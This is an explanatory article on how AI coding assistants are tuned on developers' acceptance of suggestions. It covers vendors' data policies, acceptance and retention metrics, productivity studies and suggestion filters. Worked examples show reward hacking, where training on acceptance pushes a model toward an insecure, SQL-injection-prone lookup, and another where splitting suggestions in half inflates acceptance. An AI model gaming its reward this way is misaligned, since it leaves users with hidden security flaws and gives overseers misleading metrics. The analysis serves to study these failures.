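# Training AI coding assistants on what developers accept

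## How developers' choices become training data

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a language model, a system that produces text one small piece at a time, to write or change code for a developer. The two main forms are inline suggestions and coding agents. An inline suggestion is code that the editor offers at or near the cursor and that the developer can insert with one key. Some inline suggestions are completions, which continue what the developer is typing, and others are next edit suggestions, which propose the change the developer will probably want to make next. Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) explains that GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and review code, combined both kinds in a single model for its assistant Copilot. A coding agent takes on a whole task. It reads files, edits them, runs commands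 and often finishes by opening a pull request, a proposed change to a repository (a project's files and their history) that someone must approve before it becomes part of the project.

Companies that build coding assistants need a way to tell good output from bad. Paying experts to grade every suggestion is slow and expensive, but developers grade suggestions all day without pay by using or ignoring them. So the companies tune their models on signs that developers liked the suggestions. The best-known sign is the acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. A model with a higher acceptance rate often writes better code, because developers reject code that obviously won't run or doesn't do what they want. But they can also accept code with defects they don't notice at the time.

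### One afternoon, and what it leaves in the logs

A hypothetical developer, Nadia, maintains the website of a small shop. She starts writing a function that looks up a customer's orders by email address, types its name and pauses. The editor sends the code around her cursor to the model, and two lines that would complete the function appear in grey. The assistant can already record the code it sent, the suggestion that came back, and how long the suggestion stayed on screen.

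Nadia glances at the two suggested lines and presses Tab, and the assistant logs an acceptance. If she had kept typing, it would have logged a rejection. Rejections are harder to interpret, because a developer who keeps typing may have disliked the suggestion, never read it, or already been typing the same thing.

After accepting a suggestion, a developer might rename a variable in it. The code editor can compare her file with the inserted text after 30 seconds and again after five minutes to measure retention, the amount of accepted code still in place after a stated time. Her correction is also informative because it pairs what the model wrote with what she wanted.

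An assistant's suggestion becomes harder to trace once a developer commits the file, which saves a snapshot of it to the project's history under the developer's name. The snapshot contains both the developer's lines and the assistant's, and a vendor that wants to know what happened to the suggestion has to match text across two separate systems.

She then asks a coding agent to write tests for the function. The agent reads the file, writes the tests, runs them and opens a pull request. This leaves a much longer record than a keypress does, including her instructions, each file the agent read, and each command and its result. A colleague asks for a clearer error message and approves the pull request once the message is fixed. The colleague then merges the change, and the hosting site stores the comments, the approval and the merge.

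Every entry in this record is favourable, but the code is insecure. The two lines from two o'clock insert whatever a visitor types into the email box directly into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of database language instead of an address can make the database return every customer's orders, an attack called SQL injection. The tests passed because they used ordinary addresses. This is a hidden flaw, meaning a defect that a developer is unlikely to notice when deciding whether to accept the code. If someone finds and fixes the flaw eight months later, the acceptance stays in the log as a success unless the vendor has built a way to link it to the commit that fixed the code.

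### From public code to a reward

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, engineers train it on huge quantities of text, including code from public repositories. GitHub describes the initial Copilot models as built from publicly available data and hand-crafted code samples. At each point in a file, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training program compares those probabilities with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the numbers to make that piece slightly more probable, repeating this step an enormous number of times.

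This procedure rewards code that resembles what people have published, without checking whether the code works. Common mistakes therefore become more probable in the same way that common good habits do.

Vendors then tune the model, for example with reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. This method is attractive because it only requires scoring the model's answers, not writing out the right ones. But an editor cannot measure whether a two-line suggestion is useful, correct, and secure a few seconds after showing it. The vendor therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for those qualities, such as whether the developer accepts the suggestion.

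The order lookup shows how the proxy can go wrong. Suppose the model can finish Nadia's function in two ways. The short way takes two lines and is insecure. The safe way takes five lines and passes the email address to the database separately, as data that cannot act as a command. Both work on ordinary addresses. Suppose also, using made-up numbers, that developers accept the short way 40% of the time and the safe way 30%, perhaps because five lines take longer to read than two. An acceptance earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so the short way averages 0.40 and the safe way 0.30.

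If the model offers each of them half the time, its average reward is 0.35. The short way does better than that and the safe way does worse, so training shifts the model toward the short way. Once it offers the short way 80% of the time, the average is

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.38.

The share of suggestions with a security hole has risen from 50% to 80%, but a dashboard that tracks the acceptance rate would show an improvement, because that rate has risen from 35% to 38%.

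This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted it to encourage. In this example, the model has no plan to deceive anyone and the developers behave normally. The problem arises because developers can see the code's length but not the hole, so the reward reflects only the length. If the editor had marked the short version with a red error line, developers would have rejected it, and the same training process would have pushed the model toward the safe version. Whether acceptance is a good training signal therefore depends on which qualities of code developers can judge in the time they give to a suggestion, which can only be settled with evidence.

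On-policy data is data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained ("policy" means the way a model currently chooses its outputs). Logs from last spring's model cover only developers' reactions to that model's suggestions. If the new version completes a function in a new way, the old logs contain no reactions to it. A vendor that wants on-policy data has to release a version, collect responses to it, train on them and release again.

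### A fast loop and a slow one

Nadia's afternoon can reach future models by two routes.

In the fast loop, a vendor uses developers' responses to its model's suggestions to train the next version of that model. When a developer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, the vendor logs the choice. It then turns the logs, which record both accepted and rejected suggestions, into rewards or training examples, and the retrained model makes new suggestions to all its users. Each cycle can take months if the vendor saves up logs for an occasional release, or hours, as at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor.

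The slow loop runs through the code itself. If the shop's repository is public, someone assembling the next training set may copy the merged function, and a later model then trains on it just as earlier models trained on code typed by hand. The loop takes as long as collecting a new training set and training a model on it. The developers' verdicts are lost, because whoever copies the file gets no acceptance log and usually can't tell which lines an assistant wrote. Code that one firm's assistant wrote can also end up training another firm's model.

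The amount of assistant-written code entering the slow loop is large and growing. The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding* cites GitHub's own count that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. This count covers proposed changes, so it gives little indication of how much assistant-written code ends up in public repositories.

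The loops can reinforce each other. In the worked example, the fast loop raised the insecure lookup's share of suggestions from half to four fifths. Some of those insecure suggestions reach public repositories, and a model trained on these repositories may favour the insecure version before any developer has accepted or rejected its suggestions.

Developers who don't want to contribute training data can withhold their interactions with a coding assistant more easily than their public code. Under GitHub's terms of service, individual users can opt out of training on their inputs and outputs, but the opt-out does not cover content in public repositories, which remains available for training.

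### Whose sessions enter the fast loop

On 24 April 2026, GitHub began using interaction data from individual Copilot users for training unless they opt out. GitHub announced the change for Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+. Later GitHub documentation adds Copilot Max, a plan for heavy users whose launch GitHub (2026) announced on 1 June. People who had already opted out of an earlier setting for data collection for product improvement remain excluded unless they opt in.

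The announcement lists seven kinds of data that GitHub may collect:

- outputs that the user accepted or modified
- inputs to Copilot, including the code snippets shown to the model
- the code around the cursor
- comments and documentation that the user writes
- file names, the structure of the repository and the user's movements through it
- interactions with Copilot features such as chat and inline suggestions
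- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

This covers Nadia's afternoon well up to about three o'clock. Test results, reviewers' verdicts and later bug fixes are not on the list.

Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise customers are exempt, as is work in repositories that an enterprise owns. Student and teacher accounts are also exempt, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*. GitHub does not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage. But code that Copilot processes while a developer is working in a private repository counts as interaction data, and GitHub may train on it unless the user has opted out. So if Nadia pays for Copilot Pro herself and the shop is not an enterprise customer, her order lookup can enter the fast loop even though nobody outside the shop can open the repository. GitHub may also share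 the data with Microsoft, but not with outside model providers for their own training. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, GitHub promises that a user's opt-out will also apply to any data it shares for training.

GitHub justifies the change by citing an earlier trial. According to the announcement, over the preceding year it had begun to include interaction data from Microsoft employees in training and had seen "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". The claim is plausible, since training on suggestions that people accept should produce more suggestions that they accept. But GitHub gives no figures, doesn't name the languages and doesn't say whether the rates rose for developers in general or mainly for Microsoft's own staff, whose habits the new data would reflect. GitHub also tells users that their data will help its models make "more accurate and secure"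 suggestions. That is a prediction about quality, but the only result it cites in support is a higher acceptance rate, which suggestions like the order lookup would also have raised.

Anthropic sorts its users in a similar way. According to the *Data usage* page for Claude Code, its coding agent, the company trains on sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts when the user's training setting is on. It keeps those users' data for five years, compared with 30 days for users who refuse. It does not train its generative models on code or prompts that customers send under commercial terms, unless a customer has chosen to provide them. Claude Code sometimes asks users to rate a session, and Anthropic rules out training on the answers, whereas GitHub's list includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

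Under the terms in force in June 2026, set out in Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may train on prompts, code and "editor actions" when a setting called Privacy Mode is off, and may not train on customer data when it is on. Those terms predate Cursor's sale to SpaceX, which Cursor (2026) announced as complete on 14 August. A few days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor had launched a code-hosting service, on by default for paid plans, without publishing data terms for it. A company that runs both the editor and the repository, as GitHub has for years, is well placed to connect an accepted suggestion with the later review and merge.

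GitHub's and Anthropic's terms exclude company accounts from training unless the customer agrees otherwise. The developers whose choices train the next model are therefore mostly individuals on personal plans, along with Microsoft's employees and soon GitHub's own in the case of GitHub. A team at a bank or a hospital with a business licence uses a model tuned largely on which suggestions other people accepted, and those people may have been writing code where a hidden flaw would matter much less.

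## Choosing what to measure, and what it says about productivity

A vendor that is allowed to train on a developer's session has to decide what to measure. In the order lookup, the reward came from a single keypress. The vendor could calculate several other measures from the same log, and a new model can do better on one and worse on another.

### Five measures of one session

The record starts before any code appears on the screen. In early Copilot, the editor used simple rules to spot an opportunity, a moment when a completion might be appropriate (for instance, when the cursor was not in the middle of a word). In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), who all worked at GitHub, describe what can happen next. Copilot may show a completion, the developer may accept it, and the accepted text may still be in the file some time later.

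Suppose that Nadia's next session leaves these counts:

- 200 opportunities
- 100 suggestions shown
- 30 suggestions accepted, containing 1,500 characters in total
- 24 of those 30 unchanged after 30 seconds, and 18 unchanged after ten minutes
- 3,500 characters typed by hand

The **shown rate** is the number of suggestions shown divided by the number of opportunities, so hers is 100 / 200 = 50%. Her **acceptance rate** is 30 / 100 = 30%.

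The **persistence rate**, GitHub's strict version of retention, is the share of accepted suggestions that remain completely unchanged after a stated time. For Nadia, it is 24 / 30 = 80% at 30 seconds and 18 / 30 = 60% at ten minutes. A suggestion no longer counts if she renames one variable in it, so Ziegler and colleagues also computed a looser version. It measures how many single characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the accepted text into the current text, and it still counts a suggestion if the difference is below 33%.

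The choice between the strict and loose versions matters a lot. The average developer in the GitHub study accepted 504 completions over four weeks. After ten minutes, 241 of them were unchanged and 382 were mostly unchanged. The strict measure would suggest that more than half the accepted code failed, even though developers had kept about three quarters of it with light edits or none.

Microsoft measures characters instead of suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a technical report by Microsoft engineers, defines **accepted and retained characters** as the characters that a user accepted and did not revert, checked 30 seconds or five minutes after acceptance and averaged across users. Microsoft caps each user's total at 35,000 characters to limit the influence of a few heavy users. If Nadia's accepted suggestions each contain 50 characters,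 the 24 unchanged ones contribute 1,200 characters at 30 seconds. Her total is 1,200 if she deleted the other six and almost 1,500 if she changed one letter in each.

JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, prefers the **ratio of completed code**. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the number of characters that completion inserted divided by the total number written. Nadia's ratio is 1,500 / (1,500 + 3,500) = 30%, which matches her acceptance rate only by coincidence. If her 30 accepted suggestions had been half as long and she had typed the rest herself, her acceptance rate would still be 30%, but her ratio would be 15%.

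Both companies also try to learn more from the 70 suggestions that Nadia didn't accept, since explicitly cancelling a suggestion is better evidence of annoyance than ignoring it. JetBrains computes a cancel rate, which counts a suggestion if the developer pressed Escape, clicked elsewhere or moved the cursor, but not if she just kept typing. Microsoft reports dismissed suggestions separately from ignored ones.

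### How one measure rises while another falls

The table below starts from Nadia's session and changes one thing about the assistant at a time. The numbers in every row after the first are invented, but chosen to be plausible. The fifth column counts only the characters in suggestions that are still unchanged after ten minutes, so it is a low estimate of what she kept.

| Change to the assistant | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Persistence at 10 minutes | Characters in unchanged suggestions | Ratio of completed code |
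|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 60% | 900 | 30% |
| Hide 40 weak suggestions | 30% | 43% | 65% | 850 | 26% |
| Show 60 more suggestions | 80% | 25% | 55% | 1,100 | 40% |
| Double the length of suggestions | 50% | 30% | 30% | 900 | 50% |
| Cut every suggestion in half | 57% | 46% | 60% | 900 | 30% |

In the second row, the editor hides the 40 suggestions it rates least likely to be accepted. Nadia would have accepted four of them. She now sees 60 and accepts 26 (43%), but has to type another 200 characters herself. When JetBrains tested such a filter, the acceptance rate rose and the ratio of completed code fell, although the falls were not statistically significant.

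Showing more suggestions has the opposite effect. She accepts 40 out of 160, so her acceptance rate drops to 25% while completion writes more of her program. She also has to read or ignore 120 unwanted suggestions, up from 70. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each interruption disrupts her work, and none of the five measures includes that.

The fourth row shows a weakness in the ratio of completed code. The assistant offers long drafts, and Nadia accepts 30 of them, totaling 3,000 characters. She then rewrites large parts, typing another 3,000 characters, and only nine drafts remain unchanged. The ratio has risen to 50% because it counts every character she accepts, including those she later deletes. She has accepted or typed 6,000 characters to produce a program that previously took 5,000.

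The last row comes from a warning by Ziegler and colleagues. If an assistant cuts each suggestion in half and offers the halves in turn, a developer who would have accepted the whole will probably accept both halves. A developer who didn't want it will reject the first half and never see the second. Nadia's 30 acceptances become 60 and her 70 rejections stay at 70, so her acceptance rate rises from 30% to 60 / 130 = 46%, even though her program contains the same code as before.

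Microsoft watches many measures together. Its engineers set a target before each A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. They ship a new model only if it reaches the target and causes no statistically significant loss on a set of other measures, called guardrails. This rule catches models that reach the target by clearly harming other measures, but a model can still pass with small losses. In one test of the combined Copilot model, dismissed suggestions per user fell by about 10%, while the estimated changes in accepted and retained characters were negative at both 30 seconds and five minutes. Those losses weren't statistically significant, and neither was the drop in dismissals once the engineers corrected for the number of comparisons. They note that a lack of statistical significance doesn't show that two models are equivalent.

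### The survey that supported acceptance rate

Acceptance rate owes part of its standing to the GitHub study. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know which of their usage measures best matched how productive developers felt. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview who had agreed to receive messages. Between 10 February and 6 March 2022, they received 2,047 responses that they could link to four weeks of usage data, about 12% of those emailed.

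The survey contained twelve statements, each with five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". Others concerned frustration, staying in the flow, finishing tasks faster and writing better code. The researchers turned the answers into numbers from 1 to 5 and averaged them into a productivity score for each person.

These developers accepted 27% of the completions they saw. Acceptance rate was the measure most closely related to the productivity score, with a correlation of 0.24. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means the two quantities rise together perfectly. With almost 1,800 people, a correlation of 0.24 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. Differences in acceptance rate account for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in how productive people said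 they felt.

Persistence did much worse, to the researchers' surprise. The correlation between the score and the share of accepted completions still unchanged after 30 seconds was 0.06, and it fell to zero at ten minutes. The researchers argue that a suggestion can be valuable as a template. A developer may get more from a rough draft she has to rework than from a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

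Their appendix weakens the contrast somewhat. The persistence rate divides surviving completions by accepted ones, so it leaves out how often the developer accepted anything. When the researchers divided surviving completions by all completions shown, the correlation was 0.21 at 30 seconds and 0.17 at ten minutes. With the looser definition, which allows light edits, it was still 0.22 at ten minutes, close to the 0.24 for acceptance rate. So the study gives little reason to prefer plain acceptance over a measure that counts a suggestion only if the developer accepts it and mostly keeps it.

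The study also found that acceptance rate changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model. American users accepted 21.2% of completions during working hours, about 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. Rates also differed between programming languages. The weekend difference depended on habit, since people who normally coded only on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions on the rare weekends when they worked. A vendor that compares this month's acceptance rate with last month's may therefore be measuring a change in who was coding and when. Randomly assigning users to the old and new models avoids that problem.

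### Why a correlation with perception doesn't validate a training target

Suppose the correlation had been 0.8 instead of 0.24. It would still be a poor argument for using acceptance as a reward.

The survey compared different people using the same model. People who like new tools may accept more suggestions and also rate the tool higher, even if it saves them no time. Training, by contrast, changes the model that the same people use. To learn whether a model with a higher acceptance rate makes the same developers more productive, a vendor would have to give different models to comparable groups and measure their work. Ziegler and colleagues say they could study only correlation, and give the example of a developer with a faulty Tab key who accidentally accepts 80% of suggestions without becoming more productive.

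Training can also break the link between acceptance and usefulness. When nobody is optimizing acceptance, the suggestions developers accept have usually helped them. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model toward anything that raises acceptance, including the half-length suggestions in the table and the insecure two-line order lookup. The old correlation came from a model that had not yet learned to raise acceptance in these ways. Ziegler and colleagues accept this point, and recommend acceptance rate for comparing small changes to a model but not as the only criterion of quality. They also warn that a single overall rate favours the most popular programming languages, because improvements for many users can hide a decline for a few.

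Acceptance and perceived productivity can also be wrong for the same reason. Because Nadia didn't notice the hole in the order lookup, she accepted the code and would have said in a survey that the assistant had helped her. Even a strong correlation between the two measures can't reveal a defect that the developer hasn't seen, so acceptance needs to be tested against a measure that doesn't depend on what the developer believes.

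### Preference against task performance

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured productivity using time and hidden tests. The researchers recruited 263 people and analysed the results of 243, excluding those who completed no task or went 15 minutes without writing code. Most of the 243 were computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as possible, and a task counted as complete when the code passed tests that participants could not see. Some worked without an assistant, while others had inline completions from one of three models or a chat window connected to one of four. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, except for one chat group that they added later when GPT-4o came out.

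Participants accepted 9% of completions from CodeLlama-7b but only 5% from CodeLlama-34b, a larger version of the same model. Yet the larger model seems to have been more useful, so a company choosing between the two by acceptance rate would probably have shipped the worse one. People without an assistant took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with the larger model, counting inline and chat groups together, took 64 seconds less, and those with the smaller one took 10 seconds more.

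The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the averages suggest. The gap between 5% and 9% (p = 0.19) and the 64-second saving (p = 0.12) could both easily be due to chance. The chat groups provide firmer evidence, since people with the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster than people with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). No assistant led people to complete significantly more tasks in the time available. Acceptance was still some guide, as GPT-3.5 had the highest acceptance rate among the inline models (15%) and the largest time saving (78 seconds).

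Participants who received completions from the larger CodeLlama model often complained that it lacked context, and some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. A model can annoy people this way and still help them, perhaps because they can reject a suggestion in the wrong language in a moment, whereas a plausible suggestion with a mistake in it can waste several minutes once they accept it.

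The researchers also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in place after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from the larger CodeLlama model and from GPT-3.5 stayed in place more often than code from the smaller CodeLlama model, which matches the ranking by time. They point out that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with syntax highlighting, then delete it. Persistence was a poor guide to how productive people felt in GitHub's survey, but in this study it seemed a better guide than acceptance to how they performed. This evidence is weak because the study compared only three inline models. Participants' ratings of the models' helpfulness closely followed acceptance, with the larger CodeLlama model last.

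All the models in this experiment are old, and the participants were students solving short exercises, not professionals maintaining a large program. The results can't be used to choose among current models, but they do provide a concrete case in which people may have preferred models that gave them worse results.

### Timing experienced developers

A trial of experienced professionals found a larger gap between belief and performance. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided,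 with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each.

Fixing the tasks in advance matters. If the trial had counted lines of code or pull requests, developers could have scored higher by writing longer code or splitting their work into smaller pieces. Here, the outcome was the change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

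After adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks, the result was +0.19, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes when the developer could use it. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, to 76 minutes. After finishing the study, they still believed that it had cut the time by 20%, to 80 minutes.

GitHub's survey included the statement "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". The METR developers would presumably have agreed with it, and on average they would have been wrong. This doesn't show that GitHub's respondents were wrong too, because they used a different tool on different work. But it makes it hard to accept a survey of perceived speed as evidence of real speed.

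The METR developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they accepted less than 44% of what it generated. That rate isn't directly comparable with Copilot's 27%, because the METR developers often used chat or an agent, which can propose much larger edits. They also had more work to do after accepting code. Every developer reported having to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on tasks where AI was allowed. A log of acceptances would also record little of the hour or more that one developer spent trying to solve a problem with AI before he undid all the changes and wrote the code himself.

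Sixteen developers are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for an assistant. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, with many unwritten conventions. The slowdown was greater on kinds of task the developers already knew well. Becker and colleagues caution against applying the result to newer projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

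METR tried to repeat the trial with later tools in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and gathered data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include no effect.

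METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. The trial required people to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

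If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose ten tasks would each take 100 minutes without AI, and AI saves 5 minutes on seven of them and 60 minutes on each of the other three. The total saving is 7 × 5 + 3 × 60 = 215 minutes out of 1,000, or 21.5%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the measured saving is 35 minutes out of 700, or 5%.

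Coding agents made the timing less reliable. Developers often started an agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some finished fewer of the tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none. Based partly on interviews, METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but it describes its data as only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

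Time saved may also be the wrong thing to measure. Some developers in the second trial said they chose different tasks when they had an agent. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked how much more value they produced with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that she would never have built by hand. The time saved compared with building it by hand would look enormous, but the dashboard may be worth very little to her. The survey still relies on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in the first trial.

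### Counting what developers produce

Other experiments have found clear gains. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), by Peng and colleagues, describes a controlled trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Becker and colleagues report that the programmers with Copilot were 56% faster, but object that a basic web server is unlike most professional work and probably resembles many examples in the model's training data. The trial also used one of the earliest versions of Copilot.

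Cui and colleagues studied developers in real workplaces and found that those with an autocomplete assistant produced 26% more output, according to Becker and colleagues. The result carries weight because the developers were experienced and doing their ordinary jobs. However, the assistant used a model weaker than GPT-4, so the result concerns an older generation of tools. The main outcome was also the number of pull requests, which can rise because developers divide the same work into smaller pieces, much as an assistant can raise its acceptance rate by splitting each suggestion in half. METR's first trial gives a related reason for caution about measuring output. When developers could use AI, they took longer to finish tasks but wrote 47% more code relative to the tasks' predicted size, though that difference could be chance.

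*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), provides the best evidence on what happens to the extra code. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal usage data for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. The study matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, and compares what the two did afterwards. Using the earlier year reduces the risk that the comparison developers were also using AI undetected.

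Inline completion alone was associated with a 228% increase in lines of code, but only a 36% increase in commits and a 10% increase in releases, the finished versions that a project publishes for people to use. The increases were larger with agents but followed the same pattern. Among developers who had adopted completion and both kinds of agent in the study (those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone until the task is done), commits rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50% and releases by 30%.

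Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model of production in stages. People still have to review code, merge it and prepare a release, so extra code is of limited use if they can't keep up. The economists estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how well one can replace the other, is 0.25. That is fairly close to zero, which would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

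To see what 0.25 implies, take a single stage that combines code *C* with human effort *H*, and give them equal weight. (The equal weights are an assumption for this example.) The standard formula for the stage's output is then

output = (0.5 × *C*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

When code (*C*) and human effort (*H*) are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises *C* to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to no more than about 1.26. Beyond that, finishing more software requires more human effort or higher productivity from the people at that stage.

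Developers in the study were not randomly assigned the tools. They chose when to adopt them, and may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. Among other checks for this, the economists find no difference in trends between adopters and comparison developers before adoption, and they compare their estimates for inline completion with the field results of Cui and colleagues. Their data on private repositories is limited, and the study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use.

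Their findings are also compatible with METR's slowdown. A developer can produce many more commits by taking on work she would otherwise have skipped, and still take longer on a fixed task in a project she knows well. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains among less active developers, while METR recruited people with long experience of their own code.

Vendors' measures (acceptance rate, persistence, retained characters and the ratio of completed code) all describe the writing stage, where the gains are largest. None of them covers review or release, and even the ten-minute check ends too early to measure code churn, the rewriting of newly committed code over the following weeks. An increase in any of these measures may therefore mean a much smaller increase in software that people use.

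The economists looked for that last effect in four app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since the middle of 2025, although hardly at all in one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the marketplaces. A larger share of new apps now fails to attract even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Release counts also don't measure quality directly. If Nadia's shop publishes a new version with the insecure order lookup, that release adds one to the count, just as a safe version would.

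## Deciding when to show a suggestion

The simplest way to use an acceptance log is to train a second, much smaller model to predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion. The editor then hides the suggestions with a low predicted chance, without changing the language model. De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains use two such models. A trigger model runs before the language model and can prevent a request, which saves computing power, but its prediction can draw only on the surrounding code and the developer's recent behaviour. A filter model runs afterwards and can also use the suggestion itself.

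At JetBrains, 31% of the completions that the language model generates reach the screen, and developers accept 31% of those. Only about one in ten generated completions is accepted, so avoiding the unwanted ones could save a lot of computation.

### How likely must acceptance be?

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out when showing a suggestion saves time. Suppose Nadia needs 3 seconds to read a suggestion, 5 seconds to tidy it up if she accepts it, and 20 seconds to write the code herself if she doesn't. If she accepts with probability *p*, showing the suggestion costs her on average

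3 + 5*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 23 − 15*p* seconds.

Without the suggestion she needs 20 seconds, so showing it saves time only if *p* is above 3/15, or 20%. The general formula is

break-even probability = (reading time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance).

If she also has to wait 1.5 seconds for the suggestion to appear, the break-even probability rises to 4.5/15, or 30%.

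In practice, nobody knows these times for a particular suggestion. When Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict reading time from their logs, their best model explained only 13% of the variation. They therefore estimated the probability of acceptance and compared it with a fixed cut-off.

In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) object that a fixed cut-off ignores the effort of reading. They measured that effort in nine people typing ordinary sentences. Looking at a suggestion delayed them by about 10 milliseconds if it matched what they were typing and 50 if it didn't. Judging several lines of unfamiliar code surely takes much longer. But in simulations with an idealized typist, the researchers found no evidence that a more elaborate policy beat a fixed cut-off on typing speed.

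The formula also leaves out any harm that occurs after the developer is satisfied with the code. In the earlier example, developers accepted the insecure order lookup 40% of the time and the safe one 30%. A cut-off of 35% would hide every safe version and show every insecure one. If the model wrote each version half the time, this cut-off would raise the acceptance rate from 35% to 40%, but every lookup shown would have the security hole. A cut-off of 15% would show both versions.

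### Copilot's early filter

An early version of the Copilot extension for Visual Studio Code calculated a "contextual filter score" before requesting a suggestion. If the score was below a cut-off, 15% by default, the extension didn't send the request, so the language model never generated a suggestion. The programmer Parth Thakkar found this by reverse-engineering the extension's code and described it in *Copilot Internals* (2022).

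The score came from a logistic regression with 11 features, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. The model multiplied each feature by a weight, added the results to get a total *z*, and converted *z* to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). An opening bracket before the cursor added 0.932 to *z*, while a closing bracket subtracted 0.999, presumably because a closing bracket often means that the developer has finished the expression.

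*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists a weight of 0.997 for the outcome of the previous suggestion. If Nadia's other features add up to −2, they give a score of 12%, and the extension doesn't request a suggestion. If she has just accepted a suggestion, the total rises to about −1 and the score to 27%, so the extension sends the request.

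The idea that the score predicted acceptance is a guess, because the extension contained the weights but not the training data, and Thakkar doesn't say what GitHub trained the model to predict. The features are consistent with the guess. So is GitHub (2023), which describes a small model inside the extension that used inputs such as whether the developer had accepted the last suggestion. GitHub credits this model with higher acceptance rates and 4.5% fewer unwanted suggestions. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) announced a further update to the filter. According to The Decoder's *Improved AI model boosts GitHub Copilot's code generation capabilities*, the update raised acceptance by 6% in relative terms. Neither figure measures how many useful suggestions the filter hid.

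A similar filter did badly in a two-week trial with 34 developers. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi retrained a Copilot-style logistic regression on data from their university's completion plugin and compared it with other filters. It blocked 29% of requests, but the acceptance rate was 0.62%, compared with 1.42% without a filter. The lower rate is imprecise because it comes from only a few dozen acceptances. Their best filter, which also used the code around the cursor, blocked 34% of requests and left the acceptance rate almost unchanged at 1.44%.

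### A two-stage filter tested on old logs

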